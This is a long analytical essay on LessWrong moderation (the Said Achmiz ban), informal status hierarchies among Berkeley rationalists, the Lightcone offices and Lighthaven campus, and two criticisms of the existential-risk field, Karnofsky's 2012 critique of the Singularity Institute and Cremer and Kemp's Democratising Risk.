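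Habryka says that Achmiz did little intellectual work in the rest of the thread. But Davis found that at the time, Habryka had called a 750-word comment by Achmiz there "a great comment". According to the messages Hoffman published, Habryka had also told him privately that he disliked all of Achmiz's other comments and would have preferred that Achmiz not comment at all. So Habryka's overall opinion was consistent, but his description of the thread was unfair.

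### Downvotes and author-level bans

Since 2018, authors have been able to bar particular people from commenting on their posts. They need 50 karma to do this on posts that stay on their personal blogs and 2,000 on front-page posts. Eight users had barred Achmiz. Davis asks why this wasn't enough, since authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could avoid them and everyone else could keep reading them.

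Raemon had defended the power in 2023, arguing that the site must be fun for authors and that some people are unbearable to one author but harmless to another. He was more worried about posts that try to change the site's norms. Sabien had called his list the "basics" of rationalist discourse while barring Davis from replying, and Raemon found this a bit sketchy. He leaned towards requiring such posts to be open to comments from everyone. Otherwise, a popular author could propose a rule for the whole community and choose who was allowed to object.

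Habryka's case for going further rests on what Achmiz did after authors barred him. Davis went through the comments and found that Achmiz had argued that the tool lets authors suppress criticism, told readers that he could no longer reply in a discussion, and used his own page to post a comment the software had blocked. Davis considers all of this reasonable, and most of it is. But his list doesn't include the remark about cowardice, which is the best example of what Habryka meant, because an author who knows that barring a critic will bring public scorn needs courage to use the tool.

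Achmiz suggested other remedies, including a better way for users to ignore one another, separate sections with different standards of rigour, and explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. The rules might have worked, since Raemon recalled him offering in earlier years to stop commenting in particular ways if he was given specific rules. But the moderators objected to a pattern and didn't know how to turn it into a rule, since it would have been absurd to ban asking for examples.

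People also disagreed about what would replace Achmiz. Wei Dai, a long-standing member with 41,000 karma, argued that criticism is thankless, because everyone soon forgets a correct criticism along with the post it refuted, while a mistaken one stays up under a popular post and embarrasses the critic. He therefore expected that getting rid of people like Achmiz would mean less criticism. Even a lazy objection is informative, he said, because it shows that somebody read the post and this was the best they could come up with. Habryka replied that writing posts is thankless too, and that he and others would criticise more if they didn't have to deal with threads like these.

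### Which authors had he driven away?

In a footnote, Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason they did not want to post or comment. In an earlier discussion he had listed Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich and Elizabeth van Nostrand, along with "dozens of others".

When Davis checked, Alexander told him he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Alexander later said he trusted Habryka about what the two of them might have discussed in 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz went from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose. Hoffman denied that the 2018 argument was a major reason he had left, and he had published more than 20 posts in the two years after it.

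Other complaints are better supported. Sabien had said that he kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz. Van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left, and at least three other established users had described him as off-putting or as making the site worse for them. Raemon had said in 2023 that he could recall complaints about Achmiz from seven users with over 2,000 karma, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason they left. Nobody outside the team can check those private reports, and the errors about Alexander and Falkovich are a reason to treat the reports with some caution.

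In September 2025, the user Sting asked readers this question in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away* and proposed a test. If the authors who had left because of Achmiz had more combined karma than his 17,000, that would be a strong argument for the ban. Sting excluded Sabien because Habryka had said that the quarrel with him played no substantial part in the decision. Sting found nobody else in the post or its comments who had left because of Achmiz, but acknowledged that people who had left for good wouldn't have been there to comment.

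Habryka replied that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis answered that if Achmiz really was endangering the site, we would expect authors to complain, so their testimony has to count for something. Davis is right, and this leaves a weaker claim than the one in the footnote, namely that several valued members found Achmiz unpleasant and at least one prominent author withheld work because of him.

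### Davis's charge of inconsistency

Davis's essay, which is about 18,000 words long, argues that Achmiz was treated unfairly, but its main charge is that the ban contradicts what LessWrong says it stands for. Habryka had reported that some people value the site because it forces them to get their arguments together, while others find it unrewarding because commenters attack points that weren't important to the argument. Davis thinks the site can't offer the first experience without the second, since a forum can only force people to argue well if commenters point out their mistakes. He also noticed that the unhappy authors, as Habryka described them, didn't say the critics were wrong.

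Habryka had endorsed the principle that people don't own their reputations and can't stop others from openly discussing their work. Later in the same post, he gave the dejection of criticised authors as a reason for a ban. Davis considers this a flat contradiction. Habryka could answer that the principle protects open criticism, and that he was objecting to insinuation. But Davis pointed out that when he wrote openly in July 2025 that the moderators shouldn't pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that this sort of thing could get him banned. Davis argued that if both veiled and open contempt are forbidden, the real offence is thinking badly of the wrong people.

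A critic can avoid this dilemma by saying "I doubt this happens much. Do you have an example?", which expresses the doubt openly without insulting anyone. One commenter on the ban argued more generally that people who think honest criticism requires harshness lack the skill to do without it.

Some people who replied to Davis thought he had misdescribed the nitpicking. One of them distinguished two kinds of correction. If a mathematician writes a sum that starts from 0 when it should start from 1, a reader who points this out is helping, even if the proof survives. If a driver says "I need to fill my car with gas", a listener who objects that only the tank needs filling is just being annoying. On this view, authors who complained about Achmiz usually had the annoying kind in mind, while his defenders thought they were rejecting the helpful kind. Davis answered that readers can downvote silly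 objections, and that authors have a motive to call a serious objection silly.

Vaniver, who had given Habryka the authority to form his team, defended the ban as a matter of priorities. He wrote that he didn't reject the founding values, but he saw downsides to things that Davis and Achmiz treated as having none. His example was the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660. Its members wanted to understand the world, and they thought good manners helped because people had to stay willing to attend meetings and supply data. Davis pointed to the Society's motto, "Take no one's word for it", and argued that if a useful member was sad that the others wouldn't take his word, they would have to disappoint him.

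Another participant, who had read some of the original sources, described an etiquette that partly supports both views. Members considered it a virtue to check one another's experiments, so a gentleman had no reason to take it as an insult. But they didn't accuse each other of lying and reported only that their own attempt had come out differently. Achmiz's requests for examples fit the practice of checking well. Davis said he was puzzled that the comparison seemed to argue for banning him instead of Achmiz, since he wrote 80,000-word memoirs calling his enemies liars and hadn't been banned. Vaniver said he didn't have a complete explanation either.

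They also disagreed about how people learn to take criticism. Vaniver thought the question was which environment produces more people who take criticism well, and objected that Davis's plan was just to require the attitude and let members work out how to acquire it. Davis answered that this plan would work. He recalled that a senior member had harshly rebuked him for a bad comment in 2008, and that the rebuke hurt a lot and taught him something he needed to know. His memory is good evidence that a harsh rebuke can teach, but he stayed in the community, and people who left after the same experience aren't there to describe it.

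### One administrator's decision

Habryka describes LessWrong's moderation as a "unilateral dictatorship" by its head administrator. He considered recruiting a panel of judges for serious cases, but decided good ones would be hard to find and would have little reason to do the job well. He also thinks committees mainly make decisions easier to defend. He preferred to let anyone with a complaint talk to the person responsible, who could change his mind on the spot.

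Habryka committed to waiting at least a few days before banning anyone with a long record, encouraging colleagues who disagreed to publish their reasons, and almost always letting the banned person reply. Achmiz could comment under the announcement for two weeks, and Habryka offered to append up to about 3,000 words from him. Habryka left the account enabled because he trusted Achmiz to stay away.

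Vaniver had suggested something closer to the ostracism of ancient Athens, in which citizens voted on whether to exile someone and then wrote down a name. A vote would have shown whether most members wanted Achmiz gone, which nobody knew. Vaniver also saw that the voters would know less about the case than the moderators, and that having a thousand people consider who annoyed them most could take up more time than the existing arguments had.

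Members who object to a decision can complain to the moderators or write a post. Beyond that, they can try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or Lightcone's board to replace Habryka as chief executive. Habryka admits that the exact process is less clear than he would like. At least one board member, Vaniver, had already taken a side in this case, publicly calling himself sad but weakly supportive of the ban.

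Habryka's handling of Sting's question showed how limited the right to object could be. The question had 48 karma from 19 votes when he removed it from the site's listings and made it a comment under his own announcement. He said he didn't want to spend another hundred hours on the case. Sting replied that the question hadn't been addressed to Habryka. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. A moderator shouldn't decide how prominent a criticism of his own decision will be, however tired he is of the subject. But Davis's far more hostile essay appeared on LessWrong nine months later and received more upvotes than downvotes.

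Habryka says he is comfortable with so few checks on his power because anyone can leave, and he asked those who do to say so loudly. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, the user sunwillrise quit in protest at the ban, despite having earlier granted that Achmiz had contributed at least a bit to pushing good authors away. Several people who supported the ban asked sunwillrise to stay. A moderator was less kind and revealed that sunwillrise had deactivated the account 12 times before and always come back. Alicorn, a member for 16 years with 30,000 karma, wrote that visiting the site would now leave a bad taste.

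Leaving is a weak check when everyone else stays. Davis pointed out that Habryka's team had relaunched LessWrong in 2017 partly to bring a scattered community back into one conversation, so its members couldn't simply have that conversation somewhere else. He advised readers to treat the site like Twitter, as a place that is useful for finding an audience but has no authority over how they think. He now plans to publish most of his work on his own blog and link to it from LessWrong.

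## Status among rationalists in Berkeley

Berkeley, where many rationalists live and work close together, has no public measure of status like karma on LessWrong, so newcomers have to work out for themselves who matters. An anonymous LessWrong post, *Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, describes one person's experience of this. The writer spent about two months, roughly February and March 2017, around the offices of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded.

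The writer had been to a CFAR workshop and volunteered at others, and called the experience in Berkeley largely positive, but found spending a lot of time in the community "scary". The community seemed to have a very clear pecking order, and a couple of people who claimed to be above status games obviously played them.

In the main example, the writer would say that some members, or the way they behaved, felt wrong, and the listener would ask "Why do you think that?" The listener's words and body language made it clear that they thought the writer was mistaken and needed to be "diagnosed". This happened three or four times, with people ranging from regulars at the MIRI office to CFAR instructors, and was worst when the worry was about someone of high status. The writer knew that rationalists usually ask this question out of honest curiosity, but was fairly certain that these people had already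 made up their minds.

Being asked for reasons would be hard to complain about, because good rationalists are supposed to ask for them. In his later list of discourse norms, Duncan Sabien asks members to hear such questions as friendly. Someone with only a vague impression can't give a good answer, and if they object to the question, they seem to object to reason itself. One way to tell curiosity from dismissal would be to check whether people who praised a respected member also had to explain themselves, but the post doesn't cover that.

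This is one person's account. It gives few details, and the writer admits falsifying a quarter of the personal ones to avoid being identified. When readers asked for specifics, the writer said that one person had seemed sexually threatening, but that this impression might be pure noise. One reader pointed out that anyone who hears something bad about a friend may stiffen without meaning to dismiss it. The writer had once talked for three hours with "some pillars of the community", so at least some people took time to listen, though the conversation didn't seem to resolve anything.

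### Full circles and scattered warnings

One member replied that status hierarchies are probably inevitable, since people think in terms of status whether they want to or not. The member added that a community can still change what earns status, how openly people earn it and how aware they are of it. The member saw the post as evidence that some people in Berkeley didn't notice the hierarchy, or half-consciously denied it while benefiting from it.

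Another explained that social circles were full. Events have limited places and people can keep up with only so many friends, so when someone new comes in, someone else drops out. The hundredth person a host thinks of is much less likely to be invited than the tenth. Newcomers can be left out this way without anyone disliking them, though to them it would feel the same as rejection.

A second newcomer had also felt unwelcome and offered three possible reasons: feeling intimidated by clever people, tribal instincts that nobody noticed, or a half-conscious policy of limiting numbers or maintaining quality. The newcomer could see a case for such a policy but wanted people to be honest about it. Someone who had never been to the Bay Area reported similar discomfort with about half the self-described rationalists they met, though not with effective altruists. Another member warned that people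 who use equally vague words may mistakenly think they are describing the same thing.

Habryka apologised to the writer and suggested talking to one of two people who handled complaints for the rationalist and EA communities. He reasoned that somebody sworn to confidentiality could combine reports from several people. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance that a respected member is dangerous, and that newcomers are three times as likely to feel uneasy around a dangerous person as around a harmless one. One report of unease raises the chance to about 14%, and a friend who hears it may reasonably do nothing. Three independent reports raise it to 59%. But if each newcomer tells a different friend, and each friend asks "Why do you think that?", nobody learns that there were three reports.

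A moderator moved the post off the front page because posts about the community don't belong there. A reader who lived elsewhere objected that people's lives shape what they write online, and that distant readers have few other ways to learn about those lives. The moderator, who had only skimmed the post before moving it, reread it and decided to keep it in mind as a data point, partly as a reminder not to trust high-status people too much.

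### Who may debug whom

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described the same circles under her own name in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021). The post covers her time at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and some of what followed. She wrote it after a former member of Leverage Research, a nearby psychology research organisation whose staff lived together, published a disturbing account of life there. Somebody had commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things. Taylor thought this was false, and that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

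Taylor's account of "debugging", in which one person helps another find problems in how they think or act, closely matches the anonymous writer's sense of being diagnosed. Taylor writes that, as at Leverage, people debugged those below them but not their superiors, and that someone with more psychological standing could call others defensive without accepting the same from them. Ordinary therapy is similarly one-sided, but the therapist is normally a stranger with no say in the client's job or friendships. Someone with long experience of CFAR partly disagreed, saying that they had sometimes debugged CFAR's head, though she had debugged them more often. They admitted that they had at first been too willing to defer to her.

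Taylor also describes pressure to defer about AI. Around 2017, leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within 5 to 15 or 20 years. When she doubted this, someone in the community told her that she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing. Others discouraged her from publishing her own estimate of when such AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would bring it sooner. MIRI researchers also couldn't ask each other what they were working on and had to go through an executive. Secrecy about dangerous research can be sensible, but Taylor was left without the information she needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified.

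In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believes the pressure and secrecy contributed to the episode. She also says she did some of her best research at MIRI, made many of her current friends through the community, and doesn't regret choosing the job over one at Google.

Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He attributed a series of breakdowns, including hers, to a circle around one critic of MIRI and CFAR, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this. The critic disputed the account. After they talked, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the rationalists' social network, but that the critic might not have been central to it.

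By the time Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021), her original post had fallen from above 200 points to 61, while Alexander's comment had 382. She took this to mean that readers thought Alexander had discredited her. She replied that she had used psychedelics, and had felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, before she talked much with the man. Two other people who knew him and had been psychotic said he wasn't the main cause of their illness, though a third named a fixation on him as one factor.

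Because strong votes count for so much, the scores don't show how many readers changed their minds. Those who did had some reason to listen to Alexander, who knew the subject as a psychiatrist and knew many of the people involved. But much of what he added was second-hand, and he soon had to qualify it. A little-known member with the same evidence probably couldn't have changed readers' opinion of a first-hand account as much.

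Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied more carefully. He wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in a few places. For example, she wrote that he had said "we" must carry out a particular plan involving advanced nanotechnology. He had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had offered the plan as his best concrete idea so far. He was also wary of replying at all, because other people might not criticise a former employer if they expected it to argue back. Taylor thanked him and linked to his correction from her post.

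A person who had worked at MIRI and CFAR for about three years each objected that the two organisations were much less alike than readers assumed, although they shared office space and a lunch table. This person's experience was very different from Taylor's, but they said this in no way made hers false. Both could easily be right, since people of different rank can be treated quite differently in the same building.

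### Freeman on informal elites

The two accounts describe something feminists had argued about decades earlier. Jo Freeman was a founder of Chicago's first women's liberation group in 1967, according to a 2001 reprint of her best-known essay, *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972). She argued in the essay that every group has a structure. If members refuse to set up a formal one, an informal one grows anyway, and only those inside it know how the group makes decisions. Everyone else stays confused or suspects something is going on behind their backs.

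Freeman described elites as groups of friends who also work on the same cause, not as conspiracies. They talk socially, listen to each other more attentively and consult each other before decisions, which gives them more power than other members. They bring in people who "fit in", so members rise because of their background, personality and free time rather than the competence and commitment the movement needs. Somebody with a full-time job can't attend enough gatherings to make the right friends. Freeman considered informal structures inevitable and often useful, but she objected to denying that they existed, because a group can't limit or remove power it doesn't acknowledge.

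Much of this applies to Berkeley. The anonymous writer saw a hierarchy that its members denied, and the reply about full social circles describes the elite as a group of friends, not a conspiracy. Access to that group could also affect a career. In *AIRCS Workshop How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a newcomer describes a workshop that doubled as a job assessment.

But MIRI and CFAR had executives and job titles, so this wasn't the leaderless movement Freeman had in mind. The informal hierarchy existed between and around the organisations. Nobody's job included deciding whose account of a respected member to believe, or whom to invite to dinner. The community also rarely has to decide anything together, so rank brings invitations, introductions and a hearing more than control over a common policy.

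Freeman thought that a group with a formal structure was often healthiest when it contained two or more rival networks of friends, since the other members could choose between them. The member who said that social circles were full thought that Berkeley was already splitting into two or three. *Deconfusion Part 3*, an essay on the social structure of effective altruism, says that in almost every case its author knew of, the movement's central people belonged to several of its groups at once. If the same is true in Berkeley, the split might help newcomers less than it seems, because someone who falls out with one circle may meet the same respected people in the next.

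A case like this could not easily prove Freeman wrong, because she expects an informal elite in every group. Her more testable claim is that such an elite does more harm where people deny it exists or where nothing formal limits it. Testing this would require comparing Berkeley with a similar community that elects its leaders, and nobody seems to have done so.

Freeman's more specific remedies were for members to choose people for particular tasks, hold them responsible, rotate the jobs and spread information widely. Berkeley's arrangement for complaints did some of this by giving two named people a defined task. But one of them worked for CFAR, so the wider community had no say over her job, and a newcomer worried about a CFAR instructor might have preferred to talk to the other. Not everyone in Freeman's own movement accepted her answer. The preface to a 1984 edition mentions Cathy Levine,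 who feared a return to the stifling bureaucracy of older political movements.

### Groups that turn inward

Freeman also predicted that members of a group with no definite task would put their energy into controlling and criticising one another. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article in *Asterisk* magazine, reports very similar behaviour in the small groups on the edges of the rationalist community that went badly wrong.

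Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups, along with others who knew the community's early years. According to the article, there are perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The most notorious, a loose circle known as the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Some of the others caused no serious harm. Brennan describes the community as a whole as remarkably functional.

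Brennan asked people what daily life in their groups had been like. Those from the harmful groups remembered endless talk about psychology and each other. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you meant to let down your comrades. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Leverage had the same contrast between its teams. One that was building a cryptocurrency stayed fairly healthy, while those that spent their days debugging each other did not.

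This is suggestive, but causation could also run the other way. A group already in conflict will spend more time talking about its members, and people who can sustain a practical project may be more stable to begin with. Brennan's practical advice holds either way, because ten hours of tense discussion about feelings is a bad sign.

Status is involved in several of the other causes Brennan proposes. The Sequences imply that anyone who learns to think better can join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Many of the people who want this most are lonely, ill or short of money, and most people don't have the skills for a job in AI safety. If the only work that seems to matter is out of reach, a group that offers a part in saving the world becomes very attractive. Some readers then look for someone to follow. Taylor, whom Brennan also interviewed, said of rationalists, "They do outsource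 their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

One interviewee thought that early members had helped each other become more capable and had then "pulled the ladder up behind them" by mixing only with successful people. Brennan isn't sure about this, since the early community also failed some people and the present one supports many. Brennan explains more clearly how a bad reputation, even a deserved one, made a bad group more isolated. At parties, members of organisations with a bad name, such as Leverage, had to defend their employer whenever someone asked about their work, so they went out less and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

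The interviewees disagreed with academics who treat a cult's beliefs as a leader's excuse for control. Most insisted that the beliefs themselves caused the harm, because rationalists admire people who act on an argument once it has convinced them. They may be right, but people who left a group can't easily tell whether they were persuaded by the arguments or by the person making them.

Ten interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Brennan found no former Zizians to talk to, and the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Those ties probably made people more candid, but they may also have limited who came forward and what Brennan was willing to print. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The article's title implies otherwise, and Brennan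 would need a count of such groups in other communities of similar size to support it.

Brennan recommends staying friends with people in a worrying group without making them defend the group, and being honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety. Brennan also asks members not to treat people who can't work in the field as uncool or their lives as pointless.

### An office by invitation

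In August 2021 the team behind LessWrong opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley for people who worked on AI risk and related causes. Unlike the social scene of 2017, the offices were open only to people who had been invited. They cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and around 500 to 600 people used them in total. The team announced in January 2023 that it would close them that March. Habryka and Ben Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reprints the reasons they gave to the people who worked there.

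Status was only one of Habryka's concerns about the office. He had lost much of his trust in EA and AI safety organisations, especially after the collapse of FTX, and feared he might be doing harm by helping them grow. He also thought the office had made inner circles worse. He wrote that although he usually knew what was going on, he still worried about being left out of some important event or group. He had felt strong pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", had given in, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

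According to Pace, the team invited people whose work on catastrophic risk it respected, as well as people and organisations in good standing with funders and the wider EA movement. It excluded people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many others would find off-putting or frightening. In the final year, he had chosen people mainly for their good standing, and he no longer believed that everyone invited on that basis cared about ethics or had done good work.

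This is better evidence for Freeman's argument than the anonymous post, because the people who controlled access describe and criticise their own actions. It also complicates her remedy, because personality and connections still influenced who got in even though the office had people clearly in charge and criteria they could state. Freeman would probably answer that the people affected had no part in choosing those in charge.

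Pace also noticed that newcomers' motives had become hard to judge. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether someone was interested in a piece of research or trying to work out how to get rewarded, because the questions sounded the same. Another person had joined to help find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is a prominent alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find again, they said they didn't know much about him and that a colleague often used the phrase. Pace thought that anyone in alignment who earned a little respect was quickly treated as a "great researcher" whom newcomers should learn from, although he thought fewer than a dozen people had done really great work.

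Habryka acknowledged that his doubts might have a less flattering explanation. The field had become more professional and had begun to value machine learning skill more, which he felt threatened him and people he liked. He wrote that people in this position often invent fancy reasons for preferring the way things used to be. This is a good reason to discount some of his complaints about the new arrivals, but it applies less to his regret about excluding awkward people, since there he was criticising himself.

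### Lighthaven

The same team was already working on Lighthaven, its campus in Berkeley. Lighthaven opened in 2023 and has since hosted many of the community's main gatherings, including the AI safety training programme MATS, according to LessWrong's page on the campus. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025), a press report that calls the campus a modern-day temple, describes a main building named after the game theorist Robert Aumann and a park of synthetic grass that holds two hundred people. Each spring Lighthaven hosts LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers and their readers.

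Early in 2025, a reader asked how Lighthaven differed from the office its founders had regretted. A team member replied that only about 10 to 20 people work at Lighthaven permanently, compared with more than 100 who had nearly permanent access to the old office, and that it mostly hosts short programmes and brings in people from neighbouring communities. The team member said the main difference was that Lighthaven charges for things, which the team found made social relations much less "weird and sycophantic".

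Charging probably does help, because someone who has paid for a room doesn't have to stay on good terms with the host the way a guest does. But the hosts still have some discretion. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offers better prices to projects the team thinks are good for the world. The announcement put the usual cost at about $100 to $250 per person per day, so a three-day event for 100 people would have cost roughly $30,000 to $75,000. Groups that couldn't afford this would need the approval of the hosts or a funder. Some organisers who rent the campus also choose their guests. *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, the notice for an effective altruism conference held there in August 2026, invited people to apply for around 500 places.

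Cassie Thornton, an outsider, attended an evening in September 2026 about the danger that AI might kill everyone. Thornton's *Public hands* (2026) is satire, and much of it concerns the guests' soft hands and the quality of the gluten-free pizza. A woman in the audience had to admit she didn't know the full story of a recent incident involving AI agents, and Thornton wrote sarcastically that this made her "dumb". The moderator told the crowd that there were 500 of them, but Thornton estimated seventy.

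Later, when about thirty people were left, the moderator asked anyone sceptical of the danger to raise a hand. Thornton's friend did, and she copied him, hoping to blend in. The organisers then sent the sceptics to a separate room with one of the panellists. Thornton thought this was meant to stop them from complicating the plot. It could also have been hospitality, since a small group with its own expert can ask more questions than a few doubters in a crowd. But the people who stayed behind could no longer argue with the declared sceptics.

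## Two criticisms of the field: Karnofsky in 2012, Cremer and Kemp in 2021

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute in a LessWrong post that was for a long time the most upvoted on the site. The post was Raemon's best example of LessWrong rewarding dissent. Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded and whose advice many effective altruists follow. In 2021 two researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the study of existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They reported that senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing.

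### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky had been following MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for years. He wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it on LessWrong rather than GiveWell's blog because he thought everyone who cared would see it there.

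The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhumanly intelligent AI goals that fit what people want, before somebody built one with other goals. Karnofsky thought this was too dangerous even if the work went well. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute designed such an AI, wrote a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most qualified people check it. The argument could contain a mistake, the programmers could have chosen the wrong values, or the AI could have a flawed picture of the world that showed up only after it had started changing things. He thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

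He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both work out which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data, but a tool describes that action to a person while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that very advanced AI could run as a tool too, and could even help people design a safe agent. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming every advanced AI would be an agent.

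Finally, he thought its scenario relied on too many specific developments, especially a sudden jump from specialised programs to general AI. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as blunt about the organisation. He wrote that it had produced an enormous amount of argument without answering these basic objections, had few impressive endorsements, and avoided setting goals by which others could judge it. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that supported this. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that the writer can play. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors not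 to give, and thought this would help the institute's mission more than giving would.

### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described a series of improvements, including consolidated bank accounts that three or four people now checked regularly. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over, so he read what experts advised and phoned the institute's advisers. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

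Yudkowsky was equally frank. "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this," he wrote, adding that the people he had hoped would run it had failed too. One reader asked whether the institute's staff were really allowed to say such things on the public internet, and another said they were in love with it. A commenter with inside knowledge said the institute's visiting fellows programme had given participants points for LessWrong karma and conference papers, but none for spotting ways to improve the organisation. When this commenter offered to help run it, someone there called them "too competent" for that. So the institute had been using forum status as a measure of merit, which may partly explain why nobody had fixed the accounts.

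It conceded much less on AI. One reply argued that calling a program a tool doesn't make it much easier to get the mathematics right. A systems administrator said they routinely write a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act by itself so they no longer have to attend to it. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, which at first only answered questions. This suggests that many people won't want to keep AI as a tool, though it doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer while it remains one.

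It's hard to say how much his post changed. Many of the improvements had already started after Muehlhauser and a new development director joined in September 2011, and some were older. Karnofsky noted that the new leadership was already working on several of his complaints. But he had raised some of them in a 2011 interview with the institute, so he may have influenced it before he published. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him still questioning Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that October about who was doing what. By then the institute was running research workshops and Yudkowsky planned to write up a set of open problems, which was closer to the research Karnofsky had found missing.

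Readers admired Karnofsky's manner as much as his arguments. One was "blown away" by how rational and non-confrontational he was, and wrote that the institute desperately needed to hire people like him. Another, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, called the post excellent and proposed discussing each objection separately so that none would get lost.

### The critic becomes a funder

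Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became one of the largest funders of AI safety. In a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously as a cause and thought more highly of the people and ideas around effective altruism. He also put less weight on measurable results and feedback loops, whose absence he had criticized in 2012.

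That year Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 but stated strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed one of the institute's papers very favourably. It gave another $7.7 million in 2020. Muehlhauser had meanwhile joined Open Philanthropy, and has since explained its AI grants to sceptical readers in *lukeprog's Quick takes*.

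Karnofsky's harsh criticism did him no visible harm, but the post probably didn't make his career either. He already advised people with a great deal of money, and the readers of his draft included Cari Tuna, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with her husband, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky had never dismissed the cause, and the reservations attached to the first grant show that he hadn't simply withdrawn his criticisms, so it would be inaccurate to describe him as a critic whom the community won over and then rewarded.

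### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that their field depended too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined three beliefs. Transhumanists think it is worth exploring forms of life beyond the present human one, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they think adding a happy person makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp named Karnofsky as a major funder whose recent essays strongly echoed this outlook.

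Cremer and Kemp argued that few people share these beliefs, and that it is dangerous to let a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone else should run. They didn't try to prove the beliefs false. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of them.

The beliefs matter so much because the future could be very large. One low estimate in the paper is that 10^16 people could still live if humanity stays on Earth. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, on average:

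10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10

That is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, a tiny reduction in risk is better than almost anything we could do for people now. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of unprecedented events, and that putting numbers on them makes guesses and moral preferences look scientific.

Cremer and Kemp found similar problems in the field's definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposed making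 humanity safe first and then reflecting at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that we can't identify threats to our potential before deciding what it is.

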